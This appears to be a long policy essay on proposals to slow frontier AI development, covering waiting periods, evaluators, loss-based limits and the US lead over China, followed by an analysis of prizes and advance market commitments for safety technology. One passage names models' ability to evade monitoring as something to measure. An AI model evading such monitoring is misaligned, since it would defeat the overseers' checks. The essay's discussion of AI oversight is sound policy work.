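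The plaintiffs must still prove that the companies made an agreement, because rivals may lawfully reach similar decisions separately. Four people endorsing a general direction on social media is weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs would also struggle to show that subscribers lost anything, since the companies kept releasing new models. A signed pact in which each company waited 60 days on condition that the others did would be much riskier legally. Unfortunately, that kind of assurance would help companies escape a prisoner's dilemma.

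The law therefore favours measures that a company can take without knowing what its rivals will do, and these tend to be small. Altman was right that OpenAI can begin its own safety work without waiting for an exemption, but it does not follow that companies can agree on a joint limit without one.

Amodei suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The waiver would let companies talk, but each could still abandon whatever they agreed. Customers could also ordinarily still sue even if federal officials promised not to prosecute, so a dependable exemption would require a statute.

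A law requiring every company to slow down would solve both problems, because companies would not be making an agreement with their rivals and those that would rather race would have to comply. The plaintiffs say they do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety. The plaintiffs' view of who should decide is close to the position OpenAI took in June.

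### Evaluators, agreements and a waiting period

Amodei's September plan would begin by placing outside evaluators inside each company, with desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.

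The last step is agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He compares this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

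In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) explains how such a speed limit might work. He proposes that American law require risk assessments, independent testing and resident evaluators. The government could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would also have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding. He does not object to AI writing code and filtering data for its successors, which it already does.

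Anthropic also announced limits on itself, but they are much weaker than the legal limits Amodei proposes. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passages on waiting periods. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

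| | What Anthropic has promised | What Amodei proposes for law |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model may help improve its successors | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, and longer if an agency decides |
| Models covered | Each one that advances the frontier of capabilities | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| Starting the next model | Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January | Government may block training that poses an unacceptable risk |
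| Outside evaluators | Already working with them | Required at every frontier company |

The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shorter period proposed for law. The delay in pretraining is instead meant to give Anthropic time to improve its models' alignment and the security guarding their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company may extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building and running its models to safety and security work.

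### What a 14-day wait changes

During the wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, so the company loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided.

Suppose models normally arrive three months apart, and research goes *r* times as fast with the newest model as with the one before it. If researchers wait *w* days before using the newest model, they do *w*/*r* days' worth of the work they would have done with it in that time. The next model is therefore *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days late.

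| Speed-up from the newest model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 25% | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 50% | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Even if each new model made research 50 per cent faster, a 14-day wait would lengthen the gap between models from 91 days to about 96, and would delay the company by less than three weeks over a year. The speed-ups are hypothetical, but a 14-day wait cannot delay the next model by more than 14 days, whatever the speed-up.

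More detailed forecasts predict delays of similar length. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a model by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimated that the same wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts share underlying assumptions, so they do little to corroborate each other.

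Amodei hopes that slowing down will gain "an extra year or two". None of these waiting periods comes close to that by itself.

The wait would matter more if progress became very fast. If models arrived a month apart, the same five-day delay would slow progress by about 16 per cent instead of 5. A 14-day wait would also limit a series of models, each helping to build the next, to 26 a year, while a 60-day wait would limit it to six and a 90-day wait to four. Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the device that slows a nuclear reaction. The description is fair, because the wait does little at today's speed but would limit the runaway process he fears.

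The six-week delay in pretraining probably achieves less. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments in the meantime, so it should have a better training method when it starts in January. Amodei acknowledges that this will make up some of the lost time, "but far from all".

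### Which promises outsiders can check

People outside Anthropic can see what it releases and whether evaluators say they have access, but not when pretraining starts or which model its researchers use on a given day.

Anthropic's releases did not visibly slow after the September essay. Rojas lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. This does not break any promise, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He has also disclosed two restraints that were not obvious from outside: Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and it limited the internal use of one model until it had done more tests.

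The delay in pretraining is even harder to judge. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Four days after the announcement, Anthropic published data on its models, including three unreleased ones dated August, September and November 2026. The November model was markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That fits the commenters' suspicion, since the company had a strong new model to work on while it waited. The delay could still have mattered, because without it Anthropic might have started pretraining the next model sooner. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake delay, which is plausible but not something to rely on.

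A waiting period is easier to verify if the rules define when it starts. Anthropic's 14 days begin "after training", and the company decides when training has ended. Developers save versions of a model throughout training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting the waiting period when the company sends an auditor a hash (a short code computed from the model's exact weights) of each version it wants to use. Until a set number of days had passed, the company could use that version only for safety tests. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

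The hash shows which model the company registered and when, but not whether researchers used it too soon. Checking that requires inspecting the company's records, which resident evaluators would be well placed to do.

These evaluators might not be independent enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent work inside banks because the law requires it. Evaluators who sit beside far better-paid staff may start hoping for a job at the company, and Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also quotes a critic who argues that Anthropic can withdraw access from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, whenever it likes.

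These objections are strong against voluntary evaluators but weaker against Amodei's full proposal, which would make access compulsory. Even with compulsory access, the law would need to settle who pays the evaluators and whether they may later work for the company they evaluated. Until it does, their reports are still better evidence than what a company says about itself.

### Is AI progress slowing down?

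The available data suggest that progress sped up before the pledges, but it is too early to tell whether the pledges slowed it. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, using results from 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

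The cause is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep decline partly reflects a backlog and should ease. METR has noticed that two broader measures of capability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised in a note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

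Anthropic is the subject of a similar dispute. METR reported an acceleration there too, and many people attribute it to AI doing more of the research. A writer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, thinks Anthropic may instead have had the same one-off boost that OpenAI got in 2024 from using much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds the evidence of a feedback loop more convincing. He notes that additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research, though a shortage of computing power for experiments may limit further gains. The dispute matters for waiting periods because, if new models contribute little to research, a company gives up little by keeping its researchers from using them but also delays little.

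#### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories control the pace of development by adopting common limits based on loss and other measures. No laboratory would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but warns that a limit based on loss alone would work badly.

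The main problem is that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

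Companies could also change their training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would also measure finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

Computing power is easier to measure but is not a reliable substitute. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, including some that advanced the frontier, so a limit set at that level would have missed them. Kaplan's broader set of measures is more promising, but someone other than the companies would have to do the measuring.

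### Whether to slow down alone

Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is far too small. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before humans lose the power to stop AI. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone the disaster by 84 days. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that research stops completely during each wait. With the 50 per cent speed-up in the example above, the total would be 28 days. He wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally, on the principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

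Supporters of gradual pacing reply that stopping alone could make the outcome worse. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with invented odds. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60 per cent chance when a less careful rival does, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points by dropping out. The argument is good if the numbers are roughly right and nobody else reacts, but people who favour stopping expect others to react, because a leading company that gave up its position would draw more attention to the danger than an essay could. Any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can also make this argument, and every company may see itself that way.

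A short wait has some value as practice. Lifland criticises Amodei's plan as a whole but thinks it is good for a company to try a short wait before anyone has to use a longer one. If the 14 days cause few problems, competitors will also find it harder to claim that waiting is unworkable.

Karpf mainly objects to Amodei's motives. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, because every proposal would benefit Anthropic and the company can revise any that get in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, whereas Altman postponed OpenAI's offering and cited safety work as the reason.

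This criticism fits some of the November proposals poorly. Amodei wants to let states pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from being sued for harm, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company that wanted rules mainly for its own benefit would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The proposals would also apply to every frontier company, so Congress can judge a 60-day wait without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

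### The lead over China

Amodei accepts that a slowdown confined to democracies can last only as long as their lead over China. If American companies slow down by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects will overtake them and create a serious risk to national security. In November he estimated that the lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

By that standard, his waiting period is short enough. Lifland estimates a delay of at most five months for the 60-to-90-day version, and the 14-day version would add a few weeks. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for is too long unless China also slows down or falls further behind. He wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports, which could lengthen its lead over China. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

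Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same constraint. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far more than any American lead could cover, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Whether this is wiser than Amodei's approach depends largely on how China's government would respond to a pause, which nobody has tested.

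Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. A slightly better model does not automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and much else. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, there would be little reason to assume that the country that built it would still control it. On this view, losing part of the lead through a slowdown would be less harmful than Amodei's limit implies.

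The US and Chinese governments have taken one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House announced in September. It may help them manage an accident, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

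## Prizes and purchase commitments for safer technology

A funder can speed up the development of a protective technology without asking anyone to stop work, which avoids most of the conflict over pauses and funding bans. The funder must choose whether to pay for the attempt, usually with a grant, or for the result, with a prize or an advance market commitment.

### Who bears the cost of failure

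The sponsor of a grant bears the cost if the project fails, whereas researchers competing for a prize bear that cost themselves. This affects who tries and how hard. Robinson, Ritchie and Kenny (2020), in *Aid-Financed Mechanisms for Technology Development*, point out that researchers usually know more than the sponsor about whether an idea is feasible and how much effort they are putting into it. A researcher with open-ended funding may even have a reason not to finish, because the money stops once the problem is solved. People enter a prize competition only if they think their chance of winning is good enough, and they gain nothing by taking longer than they need.

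Grants allow people and organisations without capital to take part, including small firms and charities. Robinson and colleagues think they work best when success is loosely defined, as in basic research, and when researchers have their own reasons for wanting good results. Sponsors can also make grant-holders share the risk. Britain's aid department offered Vodafone £1 million towards M-Pesa, a mobile payment system for Kenya, on condition that the company matched it.

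A low failure rate is a poor guide to whether grants are working. Robinson and colleagues cite a comparison of two medical funders, one of which gave researchers more freedom and more time to produce results. That funder's projects failed much more often but also led to many more high-impact publications.

### Three questions for the sponsor

Clancy and colleagues narrow the choice among 15 funding tools by asking whether the sponsor can describe the problem it wants people to work on, whether it can specify a successful solution in terms that others can verify, and whether it can identify the most capable performers in advance, for example from their track records or through expert review.

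| Can describe the problem | Can specify success | Can identify the best performers | Favoured tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | No | Training and other support for a whole field, research tax credits |
| No | – | Yes | Grants to researchers who choose their own direction, in-house science |
| Yes | No | No | Prize for the best entry |
| Yes | No | Yes | Actively managed research programmes, joint ventures, research contracts |
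| Yes | Yes | No | Prize for meeting a fixed target, milestone payments, advance market commitments, subsidies per unit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Purchase contracts, grants for specific projects, loans |

The favoured tools make the most use of what the sponsor knows. A sponsor that can answer yes to all three questions could still offer a prize, but it would be paying several teams to compete when it already knew which one to hire.

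A sponsor needs to know less to offer a prize for the best entry than to offer one for meeting a fixed target. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course, and did not have to decide beforehand how fast a good vehicle should be. The Ansari X Prize set a fixed target, offering $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable spacecraft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. Sponsors of safety technology often cannot set a target that is as easy to verify. Clancy and colleagues give AI safety as an example of a problem that a policymaker can describe without knowing what a solution would look like.

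### How large a prize has to be

Suppose *n* equally capable teams are deciding whether to compete for a prize of *V*. Each would spend *c*, and the probability that one of them wins is *p*. Each team then has a *p*/*n* chance of winning, so its expected winnings are *pV*/*n*. If money is all the teams care about, entering pays only if this is at least *c*, which means that

*V* ≥ *nc*/*p*

If five equally matched teams each spend £2 million and there is a 40 per cent chance that one of them wins, each team has an 8 per cent chance of winning. The prize must therefore be at least £25 million for a team to expect to cover its costs.

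The sponsor's expected payout is 40 per cent of £25 million, or £10 million. Five grants of £2 million would cost the same. Paying only for success therefore does not save the sponsor money on average, because the prize must be large enough to make up for the likely failures. The prize is better value than the grants only if it attracts more capable teams or makes them work harder or more cheaply.

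Adding teams raises the chance that at least one will succeed, but the teams also duplicate each other's work. The table assumes that each team has a chance of success of just under 10 per cent, independent of the others, so five teams together have the 40 per cent chance used in the example.

| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Minimum prize | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | £21 million | £2 million |
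| 5 | 40% | £25 million | £10 million |
| 10 | 64% | £31 million | £20 million |
| 20 | 87% | £46 million | £40 million |

The first five teams add 40 percentage points at an average cost of £10 million. Five more teams add 24 points for the same amount, which may still be worthwhile if the defence is urgent.

If all the teams rely on the same scientific assumption, they may fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of success stays at 10 per cent however many enter, and the minimum prize for five teams rises to about £103 million. Clancy and colleagues recommend that sponsors facing this problem choose a few distinct approaches themselves, which they cannot do with an open prize. Competition also discourages teams from sharing discoveries that would help the others.

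#### Waiting for the money

Prize teams have to finance their work until somebody wins. If the teams in the example spend their money five years before the award, and their investors want a return of 15 per cent a year, the minimum prize doubles to about £50 million. The expected payout would then be £20 million in five years' time. For a government that borrows at 4 per cent, that is worth about £16.5 million today, compared with £10 million for the grants.

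A larger prize does not help a team that cannot raise money at all, and Clancy and colleagues warn that these teams may be the most likely to succeed. Milestone payments reduce the problem by paying teams as they complete each stage. In the mid-2000s, NASA withdrew a contract with Kistler Aerospace to supply the International Space Station after legal and procurement challenges. It replaced the contract with an open competition that paid fixed sums for development milestones, which allowed new companies such as SpaceX to take part.

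#### Doubt that the sponsor will pay

If teams think there is only an 80 per cent chance that the sponsor will honour a winning entry, the £25 million prize has to rise to about £31 million. Such doubts have a famous precedent. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but had to wait until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*).

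A sponsor can make its promise more credible by giving the money to an independent fund at the start. This may also be the only legal way to make the promise. Clancy and colleagues note that American agencies generally cannot spend money after the period Congress sets, which may end years before anyone wins. Many agencies had no authority to run prize competitions until 2010. Robinson and colleagues suggest a trust fund at the World Bank for aid-funded prizes and purchase commitments.

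#### Rewards other than the prize

Winners also gain publicity and customers, so the sponsor can subtract the value of these benefits from the minimum prize. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent a combined total of more than $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari X Prize. Because the prize was less than a tenth of their combined costs, the teams must have expected other rewards or overestimated their chances. A sponsor should not count on teams spending so much more than the prize when the goal is a safety device that few people will want to buy.

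### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The best historical data come from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows. It announced the categories a year ahead, and its judges and engineers tested the entries, often on working farms. Brunt and colleagues collected 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 and matched them with British patents. The cash prizes covered, on average, only about a third of the sale price of a winning machine.

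Doubling the prize money in a category attracted about 7 per cent more entries, and each additional medal attracted about 12 per cent more. More cash prizes attracted entrants, but larger ones did not, probably because winners could advertise the society's approval, which was worth more to them than the money.

Brunt and colleagues also counted patents, since more entries do not necessarily mean more inventions. They had to account for the possibility that the society offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly. From 1856 to 1872 it rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed cycle, so recent inventions could not have determined their timing. In those years, doubling the prize money raised the number of patents in a category by less than 1 per cent, while an additional medal raised it by 8 per cent. An additional medal also led to 18 per cent more patents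 that inventors thought worth renewing for £50.

These results are encouraging but fragile. Over the whole century, neither money nor medals had a statistically detectable effect on patents. The effect of medals on renewed patents becomes uncertain after controlling for prize money. The largest estimates are for gold medals, of which the society announced only 16 in the years studied.

Prizes can also draw inventors away from other useful work. Brunt and colleagues found little sign of this, since inventors were no more likely to switch to a different kind of machinery when there was a prize for it. Patents in the prize categories rose even among people who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the prizes which problems mattered.

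A harder problem is that some inventors may have held back finished work until their category came up for a prize. This would make the prizes look more effective than they were, and Brunt and colleagues could not rule it out. Such delays would be a serious drawback for a sponsor that wants a defence sooner, but a prize that is always open would avoid them.

Evidence from the Royal Society of Arts is less favourable. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan 2017), a study of several thousand of its prizes, found that inventors of commercially valuable items typically chose patents instead. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society allowed inventors both a prize and a patent. A sponsor should therefore avoid making inventors choose, unless it is willing to pay as much as the patent would earn. The choice matters less for protective technology with little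 commercial value, because its inventors give up little by forgoing a patent.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

A prize can lead to an invention that nobody manufactures. An advance market commitment pays for each unit that people buy, so a company earns the reward only by supplying the product.

An advance market commitment also reduces a bargaining problem that Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) model formally in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, a buyer can push the price down without regard to those costs. A company that expects this will invest too little, or nothing. If donors commit to a subsidy before the company invests, the company has less to fear from later bargaining.

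In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the commitment in 2009. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes its terms. Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. A company that promised to supply a given share of the 200 million doses needed each year was entitled to the same share of the $1.5 billion, paid as a subsidy on its first sales.

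In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which was 15 per cent of the need and entitled each company to $225 million in subsidies. At $3.50 a dose, the subsidy would cover about 64 million doses, or roughly a fifth of what each company had promised over ten years. The average price over the contract would be about $4.25 a dose.

The link between the subsidy and promised supply was important because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a company without competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund eventually. A larger factory would only have brought in the money faster.

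#### What the commitment caused

By 2018 nearly half of the children in the countries eligible for Gavi's support were receiving the full course. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, cite an estimate that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives. But they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, so the lives saved cannot all be credited to it.

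The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines probably did little for research. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), a briefing by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that a vaccine covering the strains common in rich countries had been on sale since 2000. Vaccines for the strains in poorer countries were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up vaccines already in development, although the commitment did encourage companies to put several doses in each vial, which reduced costs.

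There is better evidence that the commitment increased supply and use. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If its coverage had risen as slowly as that of the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of published reviews of the paper, calls for further checks on these estimates.

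A comparison with only one other vaccine is weak evidence, but Gavi's final evaluation used three and also concluded that the commitment had probably raised coverage, though demand might have been high anyway because the disease was so common. An earlier review, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, gave some of the credit to other programmes and a strong recommendation from WHO. The commitment did not prevent early shortages. MSF reports that supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

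#### Whether the donors paid too much

MSF objects that 82 per cent of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, the only suppliers until December 2019. The Serum Institute of India, the first supplier from a developing country, received 5 per cent. MSF thinks that donors with better information about manufacturing costs could have negotiated a lower price.

Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little was the greater danger, because children would have gone without a vaccine if companies had refused. Under their assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk of refusal. This is a good argument for a generous price when costs are unknown, but the donors still needed to try to find out what the costs were. Both companies kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would probably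 have taken part for less.

They also argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective that the commitment would have been worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of speeding up adoption. That is a strong case for spending money on the vaccine, but an ordinary purchase contract might have achieved the same. The donors could specify what they wanted and knew which companies were close to making it, which favours a purchase contract under the three questions of Clancy and colleagues.

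The pneumococcal case is therefore poor evidence that a purchase commitment can bring about an invention. Kremer and colleagues think commitments for products still far from the market might do more good, but they expect politics to favour nearly finished products, because companies with a product almost ready lobby harder and politicians want results before they leave office. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, also examined similar commitments in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. They consider purchase commitments very promising but conclude that other measures are needed alongside them.

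### The Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance

Each use of an antibiotic gives bacteria a chance to evolve resistance to it, as the BBC's *£8m Longitude Prize won for tackling superbug rise* explains. Doctors often prescribe an antibiotic before they know whether it will work, because laboratory results take two or three days. In 2014 the British innovation foundation Nesta launched an £8 million prize for a test that could show within minutes whether an infection was bacterial and which antibiotic to use. Such a test would be a safety technology because it would make antibiotics less risky to use.

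Finding a winner took ten years. *From 3 days to 45 minutes* (2024), the announcement by the organiser, Challenge Works, reports that more than 250 teams entered. If an £8 million award had been certain and every team had had an equal chance of winning it, each team's expected winnings would have been at most £32,000, far too little to develop a medical test. The prize must have depended heavily on other funding and on the hope of sales.

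The winner was the PA-100, made by Sysmex Astrego. It detects bacteria in urine within 15 minutes and, within 45 minutes, shows which of several antibiotics will work. Johan Elf, a professor of physical biology at Uppsala University who founded the company that became Sysmex Astrego, said his group had been developing the technology purely for basic science until they heard about the prize, and that its criteria then guided their work. This suggests that the prize changed the direction of at least one capable team, although a winner quoted in the organiser's announcement is not a neutral source.

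#### What has happened to the test since

England's health service does not yet use the test routinely. *Point of care tests for urinary tract infections to improve antimicrobial prescribing* (2023), draft guidance from NICE, the body that advises the service, called the test promising but said there was too little evidence for early routine use. The draft came out more than a year before the award, and the final guidance makes the same recommendation. NICE is concerned that waiting for a result could delay treatment and that an inaccurate result could harm a patient. It also does not know what using the tests would cost the health service.

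The first study of how the test affects prescribing appeared in May 2026. In *Impact of PA-100 AST System Rapid Antibiotic Susceptibility Test on Antibiotic Prescription*, Martínez-Berganza Asensio, Largo-Rojo and colleagues (2026) analysed 199 urine samples from women at a health centre in Madrid. Doctors saw the test's results for some women, chosen by the last digit of their identification number. The test found resistance to fosfomycin, the antibiotic that local guidelines recommend, in about a fifth of the infections it detected. Doctors prescribed fosfomycin in 38 per cent of cases when they saw the results, compared with 66 per cent when they did not.

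The test clearly changed which antibiotic doctors chose. They also prescribed fewer antibiotics overall, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Nobody followed up the patients to see whether their infections had cleared, and no study has yet shown that tests of this kind reduce resistance.

A larger trial, listed in the clinical trial registry ISRCTN (2026), should help. It was due to start enrolling 984 British women in April 2026 and runs until December 2027, more than 13 years after the prize began. It will measure whether the test reduces antibiotic prescriptions without prolonging symptoms. The £8 million rewarded a working device, but the evidence doctors need before relying on it is coming later, from other funders. A sponsor could shorten this delay by paying for trials of the leading entries before choosing a winner, or by reserving part of the reward until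 clinics use the test.

### Unclaimed prizes and badly drawn targets

Many large prizes are never awarded. Robinson and colleagues cite a 2009 count of 60 prizes worth at least $100,000 that sponsors had launched since 2000, many of which remained unclaimed, perhaps because the prizes were too small or the requirements too strict. A $150,000 challenge to produce a viral protein for an AIDS vaccine attracted no viable bids.

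A prize can go unclaimed even when it is the right size, as happens 60 per cent of the time in the worked example. The number of serious entrants is more informative than whether anyone wins. If there are none, the reward is probably too small, and if many good teams fail, the target is probably too hard for now. The sponsor keeps its money in both cases but loses time, which may matter more if a dangerous technology is close to being developed. It should therefore decide at the outset when it will abandon the prize and try grants instead.

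Judges also need to be willing to withhold an award. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn. None of the entries worked well enough, so the judges withheld the medal and left the competition open. An improved machine from the American manufacturer McCormick won the medal the following year.

A prize target that is too easy to meet can be worse than one that nobody meets. Robinson and colleagues warn that entrants will try to meet the criteria as cheaply as possible and cut corners wherever the rules allow. They think prizes are better suited to showing that something is possible than to producing a finished product. A safety device that passes the sponsor's test but fails in use could leave people less careful than they would be without it.

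Sponsors can also choose a target that is clear but premature. A 2007 American law required fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of biofuel, which guaranteed a market much as a purchase commitment does. Clancy and colleagues compare its effects on two kinds of ethanol. Producers already knew how to make corn ethanol and met the targets through 2022. Ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific and engineering advances, and output fell so far short that the government repeatedly reduced the required amounts.

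## Prizes for AI safety breakthroughs

A sponsor can pay for success in AI safety only if it can define success, and nobody has a definition of a safe AI system that a judge could apply. Sponsors have therefore offered money for narrower results, which they check in one of three ways.

| Target | How the sponsor checks it | Cost of checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable result | Software verifies every step | Very low | The formal statement may leave out what the sponsor wanted |
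| Score on a test | Entries attempt tasks with known answers | Low for each entry, but good tests are expensive to build | Entries may do well on the test and badly elsewhere |
| Expert judgement | Specialists read and compare entries | High, and it rises with the number of entries | Judges may be inconsistent or reward whatever impresses them |

### What a computer can check

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how little work it can take to check a solution. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, including this one. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof developed with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No person could read all of it, but independent verifiers confirmed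 it within five days, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

The prize probably explains very little of the effort. It had been on offer for 26 years, and an AI company that helps prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics gains publicity worth far more than $1 million. The only person to win one of the seven prizes, Grigori Perelman, refused the money (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) lists the prizes' purposes as showing the public that important problems remain open, emphasising the value of working on the hardest ones, and recognising historic achievements, so Clay did not design them mainly to pay for research.

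The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet paid for the Riemann proof and cannot do so soon. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2022) require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Clay judges that acceptance in its "sole discretion". The proof is correct, but Clay also wants people to understand it, and proof-checking software cannot measure understanding.

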